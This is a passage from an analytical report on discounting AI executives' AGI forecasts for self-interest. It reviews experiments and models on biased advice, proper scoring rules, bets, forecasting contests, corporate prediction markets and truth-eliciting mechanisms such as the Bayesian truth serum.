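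The weight *w* also affects how much the leader exaggerates. In the model she takes *w* times *x*/*c* years off her forecast, where *x* is how much she wants to move listeners and *c* is how reluctant she is to exaggerate. With *w* at one half, the two and three years above are consistent with *x*/*c* averaging four years with a standard deviation of six. If listeners knew that she was exactly average, *w* would be 1 and she would take off four years, because each year she removed would move them by a full year instead of half a year. Listeners' uncertainty about her motives therefore makes her statements less informative and, on average, less exaggerated.

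Uncertainty about a leader's motive can also benefit her. If listeners know her motive exactly, she gains nothing by exaggerating. But Nguyen shows that when the standard deviation of *x* is larger than its average, as it is here, a manager does better on average if she has the option to exaggerate. An executive may therefore prefer that investors not know exactly what she wants.

Correcting a leader's published date involves finding out what she stands to gain. In *Module 4*, a Duke University lecture, Jiang (2025) cites a 2018 study by Ferri and colleagues that tested the model using American pay disclosures from 2006. The study confirmed that investors respond more to earnings reports when they are less uncertain about managers' incentives. Useful facts about a company leader would include how many shares she holds, when she can sell them and whether a funding round is open. The weight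 on a leader's statement also rises when listeners know little to begin with, which is a reason not to ignore what AI leaders say about AGI.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues say their large sample supports the view that managers manipulate earnings less than the academic literature suggests. That finding concerns audited figures, so it may not extend to AGI dates.

### Statements against interest

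An unwelcome statement usually deserves more weight, as in the model by Morgan and Stocken. Suppose a listener gives even odds that a leader privately expects a long wait. Leaders who expect a long wait admit it 20 per cent of the time and otherwise name an early date. Leaders who expect a short wait name a late date only 2 per cent of the time. Hearing an early date should then lower the listener's estimate that the leader privately expects a long wait only from 50 to 45 per cent, while hearing a late date should raise it to 91 per cent.

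Nearly all of that depends on the 2 per cent. If 15 per cent of the leaders who expect a short wait have a hidden reason to sound gloomy, such as wanting to calm regulators or discourage competitors, the 91 falls to 57. Nguyen notes that a manager in Fischer and Verrecchia's model may want a lower share price, as might a real executive who is about to buy shares or receive options.

A leader who admits that one product is late may also be believed more readily when she gives a date for AGI. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral thesis on conflicts of interest, cites 2005 research by Mercer which found that people consider managers more credible, at least in the short term, after those managers announce bad news about future earnings.

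Listeners can also misjudge a speaker's interest in giving an early date. Missing that date may cost the speaker money, as it would with Helion's promise to Microsoft. It helps to ask what the leader would gain with this audience this month, and to lower the weight if the answer isn't clear.

### Whether people discount enough

People who know that advice is biased usually don't correct for it fully. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), and Cain's thesis of the same title gives the details. Student advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Other students read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made their own estimate. The estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers were also paid for the estimator's accuracy, while others earned more when the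 estimate was too high. Only some estimators read about this arrangement.

| | Advisers paid for accuracy | Advisers paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Advisers paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest made their advice worse. Advisers whose conflict was secret suggested figures $3.32 higher than they believed, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested figures $7.10 higher. The second group may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice, or because they felt freer to mislead someone who had read a warning, but the experiment doesn't show which.

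The estimators marked down the disclosed advice, but not by enough. It was $7.68 higher than advice from advisers paid for accuracy, and the estimates were $3.93 higher, so the estimators removed only about half of the difference. They also earned less when they knew about the conflict ($1.25 a round) than when they didn't ($1.59), though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

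The true average value was $18.16, so the estimators who knew about the conflict were almost exactly right on average. This was partly luck, because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice pushed their estimates back towards the truth. The group that knew about the conflict still had the largest individual errors of the three, because some discounted the advice far too much and others hardly at all.

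Cain describes a second experiment without this accident. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of houses, had better information, and kept the same adviser for four rounds. The estimators significantly discounted advice when a conflict was disclosed, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. But disclosure again led advisers to raise their average suggestion, from about $236,000 to about $255,000, for houses that had sold for about $190,000. Disclosure seems to affect advisers more consistently than the people they advise.

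A simple warning may not help at all. In an unpublished experiment, Cain and Moore gave 112 students a figure for the population of the United States that was 50 per cent too high or too low, along with similar figures for other questions. Some students read that the figures came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The students' answers shifted towards the figures, and the warnings made no significant difference. This is a good reason to write down the independent forecast before looking at the leader's date.

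A forecast used to correct a published date should preferably come from someone who could have taken a stake in the company and didn't. Sah and Loewenstein found in three experiments that when advisers can avoid a conflict of interest, having to disclose it makes them more likely to do so. An outside forecaster can avoid the conflict by declining shares, which a founder can't easily give up.

Real investors differ a lot in how well they discount analysts' ratings. *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) examined how traders on the New York Stock Exchange reacted to these ratings. Analysts seldom recommend selling, and only 4.5 per cent of ratings in the 2004 version of the study were negative. Large traders treated each rating as roughly one step worse than its name. They bought after "strong buy", did nothing after "buy" and sold after "hold". They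 discounted further when the analyst's bank had handled the company's share sale. Small traders took the ratings literally, buying after both kinds of "buy" and doing nothing after "hold".

Small traders may not know which analysts have a conflict, and finding out takes effort, but that can't fully explain why they don't discount ratings. Someone who knew only that ratings generally run high would still discount all of them. Small traders also paid no special attention to analysts whose firms never handle share sales, even though these analysts are easy to identify and had the least inflated ratings. The study infers who was trading from the size of each trade, so it probably counts some wealthy individuals as institutions.

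Large investors had thousands of past ratings to learn from. Nobody has that many AGI dates, so a professional investor who reads analysts' ratings well may still be a beginner at reading AGI dates. Malmendier and Shanthikumar also found that conflicted analysts inflated their ratings more when more analysts covered the company, so competition didn't help.

### How the correction goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to discount twice. A slippage ratio already includes the effect of promotion, so a listener who doubles a date and then adds more time because the company is raising money counts the same bias twice. The leader may also have corrected the date herself. If she privately expected three years, remembered her past misses and announced six, doubling produces twelve. Musk told shareholders in 2018 that it would be wise to add time to his dates, and if he ever starts adding it himself,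 his old ratio will be too large. An outside forecast can also include a discount already. If an outsider reached ten years by doubling the five years that most company leaders were quoting, that forecast is based only on the industry's dates.

A slippage ratio also assumes that progress will continue at its past pace. If a technology needs six more years at that pace, but the pace doubles after two years, it arrives in four. Some AI forecasts have come true early, such as Schrittwieser's about models working alone for a full day. A ratio taken from cars and fusion reactors may be too high for software that helps write its successor. It could also be too low if the remaining problems are harder than the ones already solved.

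Restricting the class to recent forecasts, to allow for a change in pace, creates a bias of its own. Of the forecasts made in the past two years, only those whose technology arrived within two years can have come true. The long-range forecasts are all still open, so they provide almost no evidence about whether long-range dates have become more accurate. A listener who suspects that the pace has changed can lower the ratio somewhat and widen the spread, but should admit that the size of the adjustment is a guess.

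Leaders may also adapt to the correction. Once investors routinely double a leader's forecasts, she has to say one and a half years if she expects three and wants them to reach the same number. If she wants to mislead them, doubling makes it easier, because every year she takes off her forecast takes two years off theirs. The advisers with the coin jars roughly doubled their exaggeration when they knew that a warning was attached to their advice. If leaders also exaggerate more, a ratio measured before investors began correcting forecasts will be too small.

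Giving a leader's forecast less weight is safer than multiplying it by a larger number. If investors move their own estimates by only half a year for each year she takes off hers, she gains half as much from exaggerating, and in Fischer and Verrecchia's model she exaggerates less. This holds only when all investors discount her forecast in the same way. If some still take it literally, as small traders took analysts' ratings, she may exaggerate more, as in the model by Kartik and colleagues.

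## Payments, bets and markets when the outcome will be known

If listeners can't tell how far a leader has shifted her forecast, they can try to remove her reason for shifting it, for example by paying her for accuracy once the outcome is known. This works only if she expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes, which some natural payment formulas don't ensure.

Suppose an expert privately gives a technology a 30 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. A client offers her $1,000, minus $10 for every percentage point by which her forecast misses. The client scores the forecast against 100 per cent if the technology arrives and zero if it doesn't. An honest forecast of 30 per cent earns $300 in the first case and $700 in the second, so she expects $580. If she says zero, she expects $700. The client will therefore hear zero from her and from everyone else who thinks the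 chance is below a half.

A proper scoring rule is a formula that avoids this problem. The best known is the quadratic rule, which Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In the form given by Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, but with the top payment set at *A*, a forecaster who reports the probability *r* earns

*A* × [1 − (*x* − *r*)²]

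where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she privately believes the probability is *p*, her expected pay works out as

*A* × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²]

Her report affects only the last term, which costs her nothing when *r* equals *p* and lowers her expected payment otherwise. With *A* at $1,000, she expects $790 for saying 30 per cent, her true belief, and $700 for saying zero. A small lie costs her little, though, since saying 35 per cent instead of 30 lowers her expected payment by $2.50.

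### When the speaker has an outside stake

That cheapness matters as soon as she has another reason to sound optimistic. Let *k* be what she would gain from raising her reported probability all the way from 0 to 100 per cent, and suppose she gains in proportion for smaller changes. Her best report is then

*r* = *p* + *k* / (2*A*)

The first point of exaggeration costs a forecaster almost nothing, but each further point costs more than the last, so she keeps exaggerating until the next point would cost as much as it brings in.

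The table shows what a leader who believes the probability is 30 per cent would say if *k* were $100 million, or $1 million for each percentage point. $1 million is 0.001 per cent of the value of a $100 billion company.

| Top payment for accuracy (*A*) | Exaggeration | What she says |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | As much as the scale allows | 100% |
| $100 million | 50 points | 80% |
| $200 million | 25 points | 55% |
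| $500 million | 10 points | 40% |
| $1 billion | 5 points | 35% |

Holding the distortion to five points therefore takes a top payment of $1 billion, and halving the distortion again would take $2 billion. The client could recover most of this by charging her a fixed fee, which wouldn't affect her forecast, but she would still have to accept an enormous gamble. After saying 35 per cent, she would earn about $578 million if the technology arrived and $878 million if it didn't, so she would be $300 million better off if her own company's project missed the deadline.

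Smaller payments can still help a client who knows *k* and can subtract the exaggeration, just as they could correct dates for a known bias. But if *A* is $200 million and the client knows only that *k* is between $50 million and $150 million, a leader who reports 55 per cent could believe anything from 17.5 to 42.5 per cent. If *A* is $50 million, every leader says 100 per cent, so the client cannot work out what any of them believes.

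### Offsetting the stake

The client can cancel the expert's interest in the decision instead of outweighing it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a decision maker who will act on an expert's forecast when the expert cares which action follows. In its toy example, a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony consults a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an ordinary proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision. The deduction cancels her gain and leaves only the score, so she does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form.

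Suppose an investor will fund a company if its leader forecasts at least a 40 per cent chance of success. The leader believes the chance is 30 per cent, and she would gain $10 million from the investment. Under a quadratic score with a top payment of $1 million, forecasting 40 per cent costs her $10,000 and brings in $10 million. If the investor deducts $10 million whenever the investment goes ahead, she no longer has a reason to inflate her forecast.

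She also has no reason to agree to this, since she would do better by refusing to forecast and hoping the investor puts money in anyway. Boutilier's strictest condition for participation is that she must end up at least as well off as under her favourite decision. To meet it, the investor has to give her the $10 million when her forecast leads to no investment, and nothing extra when it leads to one. That payment may be worth it if a bad investment would lose $200 million. But an investor known for paying people to admit that their technology won't work would soon attract many people whose technologies don't work.

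The leader doesn't have to know the investor's 40 per cent threshold beforehand, as long as she can check afterwards what the investor did. Keeping the threshold secret without compensating her reduces her incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. But the investor has to know what each possible decision is worth to the leader. Boutilier shows that if the investor knows each of these values only to within a range of width *δ*, the leader can gain at most 2*δ* by lying, or at most *δ* if the investor always uses the same point in the range, such as the midpoint.

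Suppose the investor thinks the investment is worth between $8 million and $12 million to the company leader and compensates her for $10 million. If it is actually worth $12 million, she still gains $2 million if the investor agrees to invest. A top payment of $200 million for accuracy would stop her from shifting her forecast by more than 10 points. Without compensation, the top payment would have to be $1.2 billion. If the investment is actually worth $8 million, she is overcompensated and has a reason to understate her company's prospects.

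The remaining lies also do limited damage. A leader who can profitably move her forecast by only 10 points will lie only if her real estimate is between 30 and 40 per cent. That close to the threshold, the investor loses little by making the wrong choice.

This suits a private negotiation much better than a public forecast. When the head of an AI company publicly predicts a date for AGI, thousands of investors, recruits and officials may respond, and nobody knows what their responses are worth to her. Boutilier advises seeking forecasts from experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests already match the decision maker's, or from employees, whose managers can require a forecast without paying extra for it.

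### Rewards that come early

Even an outside forecaster with no shares has a reason to name early dates. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, note that a forecast such as "it will arrive by 2035" can come true next year but can't fail until 2035. Someone who gave it a high probability may therefore be rewarded sooner than someone who gave it a low one. So a forecaster who prefers early rewards will lean towards "yes", even under a proper scoring rule.

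In their simplest case, an event can happen at an early date, at a late date or not at all. A reward at the early date is worth 1 + *d* times as much to the forecaster as the same reward later. If *p* is her probability that the event happens at all, and *p*₁ is the part of it that falls on the early date, her best report is

(*p* + *p*₁*d*) / (1 + *p*₁*d*)

If she believes the event has a 30 per cent chance of happening, including a 20 per cent chance of happening early, and she values early rewards 50 per cent more than late ones, she will report about 36 per cent. If she were perfectly patient, or if the event couldn't happen early, she would report 30 per cent.

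The effect on forecasts of dates can be larger. For these, Hoga and Lehmann apply the quadratic rule to the forecast probability that the event will have happened by each possible date, then add up the errors. Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 20 years, so her honest median is 10 years. If she discounts future rewards by 5 per cent a year, the forecast that pays her best has a median of 7.6 years. At 10 per cent, the median is 5.7 years. An extremely impatient forecaster would put all her probability on the earliest date she thought possible.

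Hoga and Lehmann looked for this bias on Metaculus, a website where forecasters earn reputation points soon after each question is settled. They sorted questions by hand into those with a fixed date, such as who would control the US Senate after an election, and those that could come true early, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge to Crimea before 2024. They compared how 202 active forecasters did on the two kinds. Of the events given a 25 per cent chance, 23.2 per cent of the fixed-date ones happened, but only 17.1 per cent of those that could happen early did.

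The gap remained when they compared each forecaster only with themselves and reweighted the questions so that both groups of questions covered similar topics. According to their fitted model, an event with a true 70 per cent chance gets an average forecast of 79 per cent if it can happen early.

Impatience probably isn't the whole explanation. Forecasters would have to value points for an early result almost 50 per cent more than points at the deadline to produce a gap of that size at the 25 per cent mark. Few people are that impatient about reputation points, especially when half of the forecasts looked less than four months ahead. A simpler explanation is that forecasters expect dramatic events to happen sooner than they do. Hoga and Lehmann think such a bias is unlikely, because forecasts were too low instead of too high on a small set of questions asking whether something would *not*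 happen. But forecasters who expected events too soon would also make that mistake. An experiment could separate the two explanations by paying one group when the event happened and another on a fixed day.

Either way, forecasts of events that could come early were too high, and AGI is such an event, so an independent forecast used to correct a leader's date may also be too early.

As a remedy, Hoga and Lehmann prefer asking whether something will have happened by a given day and paying everyone on that day, even if the answer is clear years earlier. A contest organiser can do this, but nobody can make an audience wait until then to admire a commentator who has already been proved right. Paying in 2040 for a forecast about 2040 also gives people little reason to think hard now. Larger rewards for later dates could offset that, if the organiser knew how impatient each forecaster was. Some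 methods avoid the wait by paying people without using the outcome, though they have other problems.

### Public bets

A bet is a cruder way of paying for accuracy, but anyone can offer one. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, by convincing judges in conversation that it was human, before the end of 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would, and the winnings will go to charity.

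Critics more often offer bets that company leaders ignore. Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that Musk's April 2024 guess about smarter-than-human AI was wrong. Another backer raised the offer to $10 million, but Musk didn't accept.

That silence is only weak evidence that Musk doubts his forecast, because almost everyone in his position would ignore such an offer. Suppose 95 per cent of leaders who believe their forecasts would turn down a critic's public bet, as would 98 per cent of those who don't. A listener who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a leader was insincere should raise that only to 51 per cent after a refusal. A sincere leader may expect a long argument about what "smarter than any human" means, or may not want to give the critic publicity. Ten million dollars also means very little to someone with Musk's fortune.

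A further problem with bets on AGI is that the winner may not need the money. Someone might give AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and think a dollar will be worth half as much to her if it does, because everyone will be richer. For each dollar she bet on AGI at even odds, she would expect to win the equivalent of 30 cents and lose 40. She should therefore refuse the bet, even though she thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive by then. A company leader has an even stronger reason to refuse, because her shares already pay off if AGI arrives. If she bet at all, it would make financial sense to bet against her own forecast.

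Accepting a bet doesn't prove that a leader is sincere either. A leader who expects to gain $5 million from looking confident will take a $1 million bet that she is sure to lose. The gain from publicity corresponds to *k* in the scoring rule, and most bets are far too small to outweigh it.

Bets would reveal more if the two sides agreed on the terms in private, where accepting wins no public approval, and if the bet were offered at several different odds. Ignoring complications about what the money is worth, someone who will bet at even money but won't risk $3 to win $1 is probably between 50 and 75 per cent sure.

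### Contests

Organisers rarely pay every forecaster according to a proper scoring rule. They usually rank people by score and give the best a prize, which rewards exaggeration, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80 per cent chance and another believes it has a 90 per cent chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of winning. If she says 95 per cent instead, she thinks her chance rises to 80 per cent, because she now wins if the event happens.

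Andrew Landgraf did this in 2017, when he won a contest run by the data-science site Kaggle to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. He explained afterwards that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five rather than the most accurate one.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They instead choose the winner by a lottery that gives more accurate forecasters better chances. With two people, each one's chance of winning can be half of (1 + own score − the other's score), using the quadratic score with a maximum of 1. The forecaster who believes 80 per cent then expects a 50.5 per cent chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4 per cent if she says 95.

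That removes the reason to exaggerate, but the prize is awarded almost at random. To reduce this problem, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each of many events and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. This method suits AGI forecasts poorly, because there is only one arrival to forecast and questions about the steps towards it are closely related.

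Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed that the scoring rule then used by the forecasting site Good Judgment Open wasn't proper, so a forecaster could sometimes improve her expected score by entering a probability much higher than she believed. Sites that rank people by their average squared error also reward them for avoiding hard questions. Someone whose average is 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question where the true chance is between 10 and 90 per cent, even if she knows that chance exactly. Most interesting questions about AI fall in that range.

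Metaculus had nearly the opposite fault, because it rewarded people for answering many questions. One of the two authors, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the crowd's median every time. A crowd forecast that contains many copies looks better supported than it is. Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know, since rivals can use it.

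### Markets inside companies

Employees often know that a project is late before its leader says so in public. In a prediction market, they can trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 40 cents, its price implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of the event.

In the late 1990s, Gerhard Ortner ran an early market of this kind at Siemens in Austria on whether a software project would meet its deadline. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's 2004 survey *Prediction Markets* reports that the traders correctly predicted it wouldn't, while the company's ordinary planning tools suggested it could. This was only one project, but it is close to this report's subject because the staff doubted the official date and were right.

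Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three much larger examples, at Google, Ford and an anonymous basic-materials company they call Firm X. Markets beat the companies' own experts at all three, cutting the average squared error by as much as a quarter. An earlier draft with the same main title, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), reports an improvement of about a quarter at Ford, where the experts' job was to forecast weekly car sales, and under 10 per cent at Firm X, where a small group of chosen employees traded on economic news and commodity prices. The Ford improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with only 13 weeks of data.

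Google employees traded in internal markets on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, for raffle prizes worth roughly $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. Their trading was too optimistic about Google overall. They weren't noticeably too optimistic about demand for the company's products, and they were slightly pessimistic about outside events, but they overpriced the timely completion of projects by about 24 percentage points, after adjusting for the general level of prices. Their largest error was therefore about something they controlled, and an AI company's leader makes the same kind of prediction when she gives a date for her next system.

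Some of the optimism may have been an attempt to please management. People working on a project, and their friends, made about a tenth of the trades and tended to bet on good outcomes. There is also good evidence that some of the optimism was sincere. When Google's share price rose by 2 per cent, contracts on good outcomes rose three or four points above their usual price, and the effect disappeared within a couple of days. People trying to please management would have no reason to try harder on days when the share price rose. New employees, most of them straight from university, were also more optimistic than others. They may not yet have learned that Google's deadlines were partly aspirational. The company advised its teams to set goals that they would meet about 65 per cent of the time.

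The bias had almost disappeared by the end of the two and a half years that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. Experienced traders bet against it and made money, and people who lost tended to stop trading. Well-connected programmers at headquarters, who knew the company but weren't defending their own project, were among those who pushed prices back down. (The 2013 draft also found optimism at Ford, in short-lived markets on new car features, but the summary of the published version mentions it only at Google.)

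An internal market can reduce both promotion and optimism, but it needs many questions that settle quickly so that traders can learn from their mistakes. A market on when AGI will arrive would settle only once. Its traders would also all be people who chose to work at an AI company, and they can't correct for a belief that nearly all of them share.

Management may not want the answer anyway. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known failure. Google's management was more receptive in one case. At a company meeting, a senior executive admitted that Google had failed for six quarters to fill an important job and that the market had predicted this. The executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company",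 and Google then changed its plans and filled the job that quarter. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* likewise describes a mixed record at Google and elsewhere.

Managers can have respectable reasons for this. A market price that shows a flagship product running late is inside information, so the company may have to stop its staff from trading its shares or tell shareholders about the delay early. Google never ran markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. An AI company preparing to sell shares would have the same reason to avoid a market on its most important launch.

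### Manipulating the price

If investors watched a public market on AGI, a company leader could try to influence them by trading in it. Ford's market used an automated dealer that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. Suppose a public market used the same kind of dealer with a subsidy of about $70,000, and the price matched the leader's honest forecast of 30 per cent. Pushing it to 50 per cent would cost her about $8,200 on average. If each point is worth $1 million to her, as in the earlier example, she would gain $20 million. That would cover more than 2,000 further pushes if other traders kept moving the price back down.

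Those other traders are the main defence. Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested this in a laboratory (*Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market*, 2006). Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount it wouldn't pay and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out what it would pay. In some sessions, certain traders earned extra money if the price was high. These traders bid more, but prices were no less accurate, because the others expected this and adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade.

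*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) shows in a model that manipulation can make prices more accurate. A manipulator trades at bad prices, so anyone with better information can profit at her expense, which gives people a reason to look for it. The argument depends on other traders being able to find that information. Outsiders can investigate a candidate's chances in an election, but the best evidence about an unreleased AI system is inside the company, where the leader can see it and most of the people trading against her can't.

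Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed as well. Traders in several public markets have bet against apparent manipulators and reduced their effect, but one study found that manipulators seemed to have moved prices in a 1999 Berlin election market. In another experiment, Jian and Sami (2012) found that the damage from manipulation depends on how one trader's private information relates to another's.

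A manipulator can also do harm without moving the price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran an experiment in which managers could base decisions on a market's prices. The managers underused the information in those prices when manipulators were present, and they chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation that wasn't happening.

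## Rewarding honest answers when the outcome is far off

A promise of $1,000 in 2045 is worth about $165 today to an expert who discounts future money by 10 per cent a year, so it gives them little reason to think carefully about whether AGI will arrive by then.

The reward may also be worth least in the case the client is asking about. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who must estimate a firm's chance of bankruptcy and will be paid only if the firm survives. She does best to report zero, whatever the real risk. A forecaster who expects AGI to make money nearly worthless has the same reason to say that AGI won't come.

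Some methods instead pay people soon after they answer, based on how their answers compare with other people's. Lehmann reviews more than 25 of them and thinks a client who can check the outcome shouldn't use any. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty whatever other people say, while these methods reward it only if other people are honest too.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks each respondent for her own answer and for the share of the group she thinks will give each possible answer. If she gives answer *k*, her score is

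ln(*x*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of the group that gave her answer, and *ȳ*ₖ is the group's average prediction of that share (a geometric mean). The first part is positive when her answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part sums over all possible answers *j*, where *y*ⱼ is her own prediction of each answer's share. It is zero if she predicts the shares exactly and negative otherwise.

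Suppose ten experts have to say whether AGI will arrive by 2030. They all start out thinking that either six of them or two of them believe it will, with equal chances. Each then treats her own opinion as a small sample of the group's. By Bayes' rule, a believer raises the chance that there are six believers to three quarters, so she predicts that 50 per cent will say yes. A doubter lowers it to one third and predicts 33 per cent. If there are in fact six believers and everyone is honest, these are the scores:

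| Answer | Number of experts | Predicted share saying yes | First part | Second part | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 50% | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| No | 4 | 33% | −0.34 | −0.15 | −0.49 |

The experts collectively predicted that about 43 per cent would say yes, and 60 per cent did, so those who said yes score well. The scores don't depend on whether AGI arrives by 2030. If only two experts had said yes, those who said no would have scored higher.

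Each expert answers before she knows how many believers there are. Ignoring her own small effect on the totals, a believer expects 0.11 from the first part of the score if she says yes and −0.19 if she says no. A doubter expects 0.05 if she says no and −0.28 if she says yes. Honest answers have the higher expected score because people who hold a view expect it to be more common than others do, so each expert thinks the group will underestimate how many people share her real view. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as everyone else tells the truth.

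The proof assumes that all respondents start from the same expectations, that people with the same evidence draw the same conclusions from it, and that they care only about the score. Lehmann points to public datasets in which people's starting expectations often differed widely. They plainly differ on AGI, where LeCun and Altman would not agree beforehand on how many experts are likely to believe in a 2030 date.

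The proof also assumes a large group, because in a small one a liar noticeably changes the total that determines her own score. Among the ten experts, a doubter who says yes raises the number of yes answers from six to seven, or from two to three. This raises her expected score on the first part if she lies from −0.28 to 0.04, almost as much as the 0.05 she would expect for honesty. In a group of five with either three believers or one, she would do clearly better by lying, with an average total score of about 0.12, compared with −0.03 for telling the truth. Researchers have since designed versions for as few as two or three people, though these usually have more complicated rules.

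### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback*, a working paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), describes peer prediction, a method that looks simpler than Prelec's. A journal published the method a year after Prelec's paper. The respondent gives only her own answer. From it, the organiser calculates the probability that someone with that opinion should give to another respondent saying yes. Once the other respondent answers, the organiser scores that probability with a proper scoring rule.

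In a much larger group with the same starting expectations as before, either 60 or 20 per cent are believers. The organiser treats a "yes" as a forecast that a randomly chosen peer has a 50 per cent chance of saying yes, and a "no" as a forecast of 33 per cent. Under a quadratic rule with a top payment of $1,000, a believer expects $750 for honesty and $722 for lying, while a doubter expects $778 for honesty and $750 for lying. Honesty earns each of them only about $28 more, and the organiser can calculate the payments only by knowing the group's starting expectations, which the truth serum doesn't require.

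Collusion is a worse problem. If everyone agrees to say no, each person earns $889, more than either a believer or a doubter expects to earn by answering honestly. Lehmann describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a simple game of this kind over many rounds. The workers soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, while a comparison group paid a flat fee was more honest. The conditions were unfavorable to the method, because the game was easy to manipulate and telling the truth took no effort. But the result shows that badly chosen incentive payments can make people less honest than a flat fee would.

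### Choice matching

*Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) introduced choice matching, which uses a second question that the organiser can score properly. The respondent's pay depends partly on her own score on that question and partly on the average score of the other people who gave the same answer as she did to the first. Cvitanić and colleagues focus on second questions that ask respondents to predict other people's answers, but the second question can also be about an event in the near future.

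Suppose the first question is whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and the second is the probability that an AI system will pass some demanding test by the end of next year. Believers in AGI by 2030 put that probability at 80 per cent, and doubters put it at 40. Half of each person's pay depends on her own forecast and half on her group's, again with a top payment of $1,000. A doubter who admits her doubts expects $760. If she claims to be a believer, she expects only $680, because half of her pay then depends on forecasts of 80 per cent, which she thinks are much too high.

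Choice matching works only if the two opinions are correlated. In a study that Lehmann reviews, Zawojska and Krawczyk asked Warsaw residents what they would pay for new solar panels, and paired this with a question about giving money to reforestation. In a survey, only 54 per cent of participants thought that people who would pay more for the panels would also give more to reforestation, and 25 per cent thought the opposite. The same problem arises with AI, where a researcher can expect rapid progress in coding next year and still doubt that the same methods will lead to AGI. A company leader may also be able to influence whether her own system passes the test. And if nobody else gives the same answer as her to the first question, there are no other forecasts to pair her with.

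### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divided good forecasters into two teams that couldn't communicate. Each forecaster predicted the other team's median forecast and earned more the closer she came. If she expected the other team to research the question carefully and report what it found, her best guess at its median was also her best guess at the truth.

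To test whether this makes forecasts less accurate, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 online participants ten questions that would be settled within a month, on subjects such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes by trying to come closest to the actual outcomes, and another by trying to come closest to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. A third group had the same chance of a prize however well they forecast. On a scale where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 in the first group, −0.52 in the second and −0.34 in the third.

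So predicting the experts worked about as well as predicting the outcome. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, people predicting the experts did slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61), though still better than the third group. Lehmann notes that participants were predicting an elite panel, which they could reasonably expect to be close to the truth. They might have trusted a panel of people like themselves less.

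The second study used the method as intended. In the summer of 2020, two independent teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how much each of 13 policies, or bundles of policies, would change that number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but both greatly underestimated deaths. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, when there were nearly 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September.

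In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, but the difference averaged only about 15 per cent.

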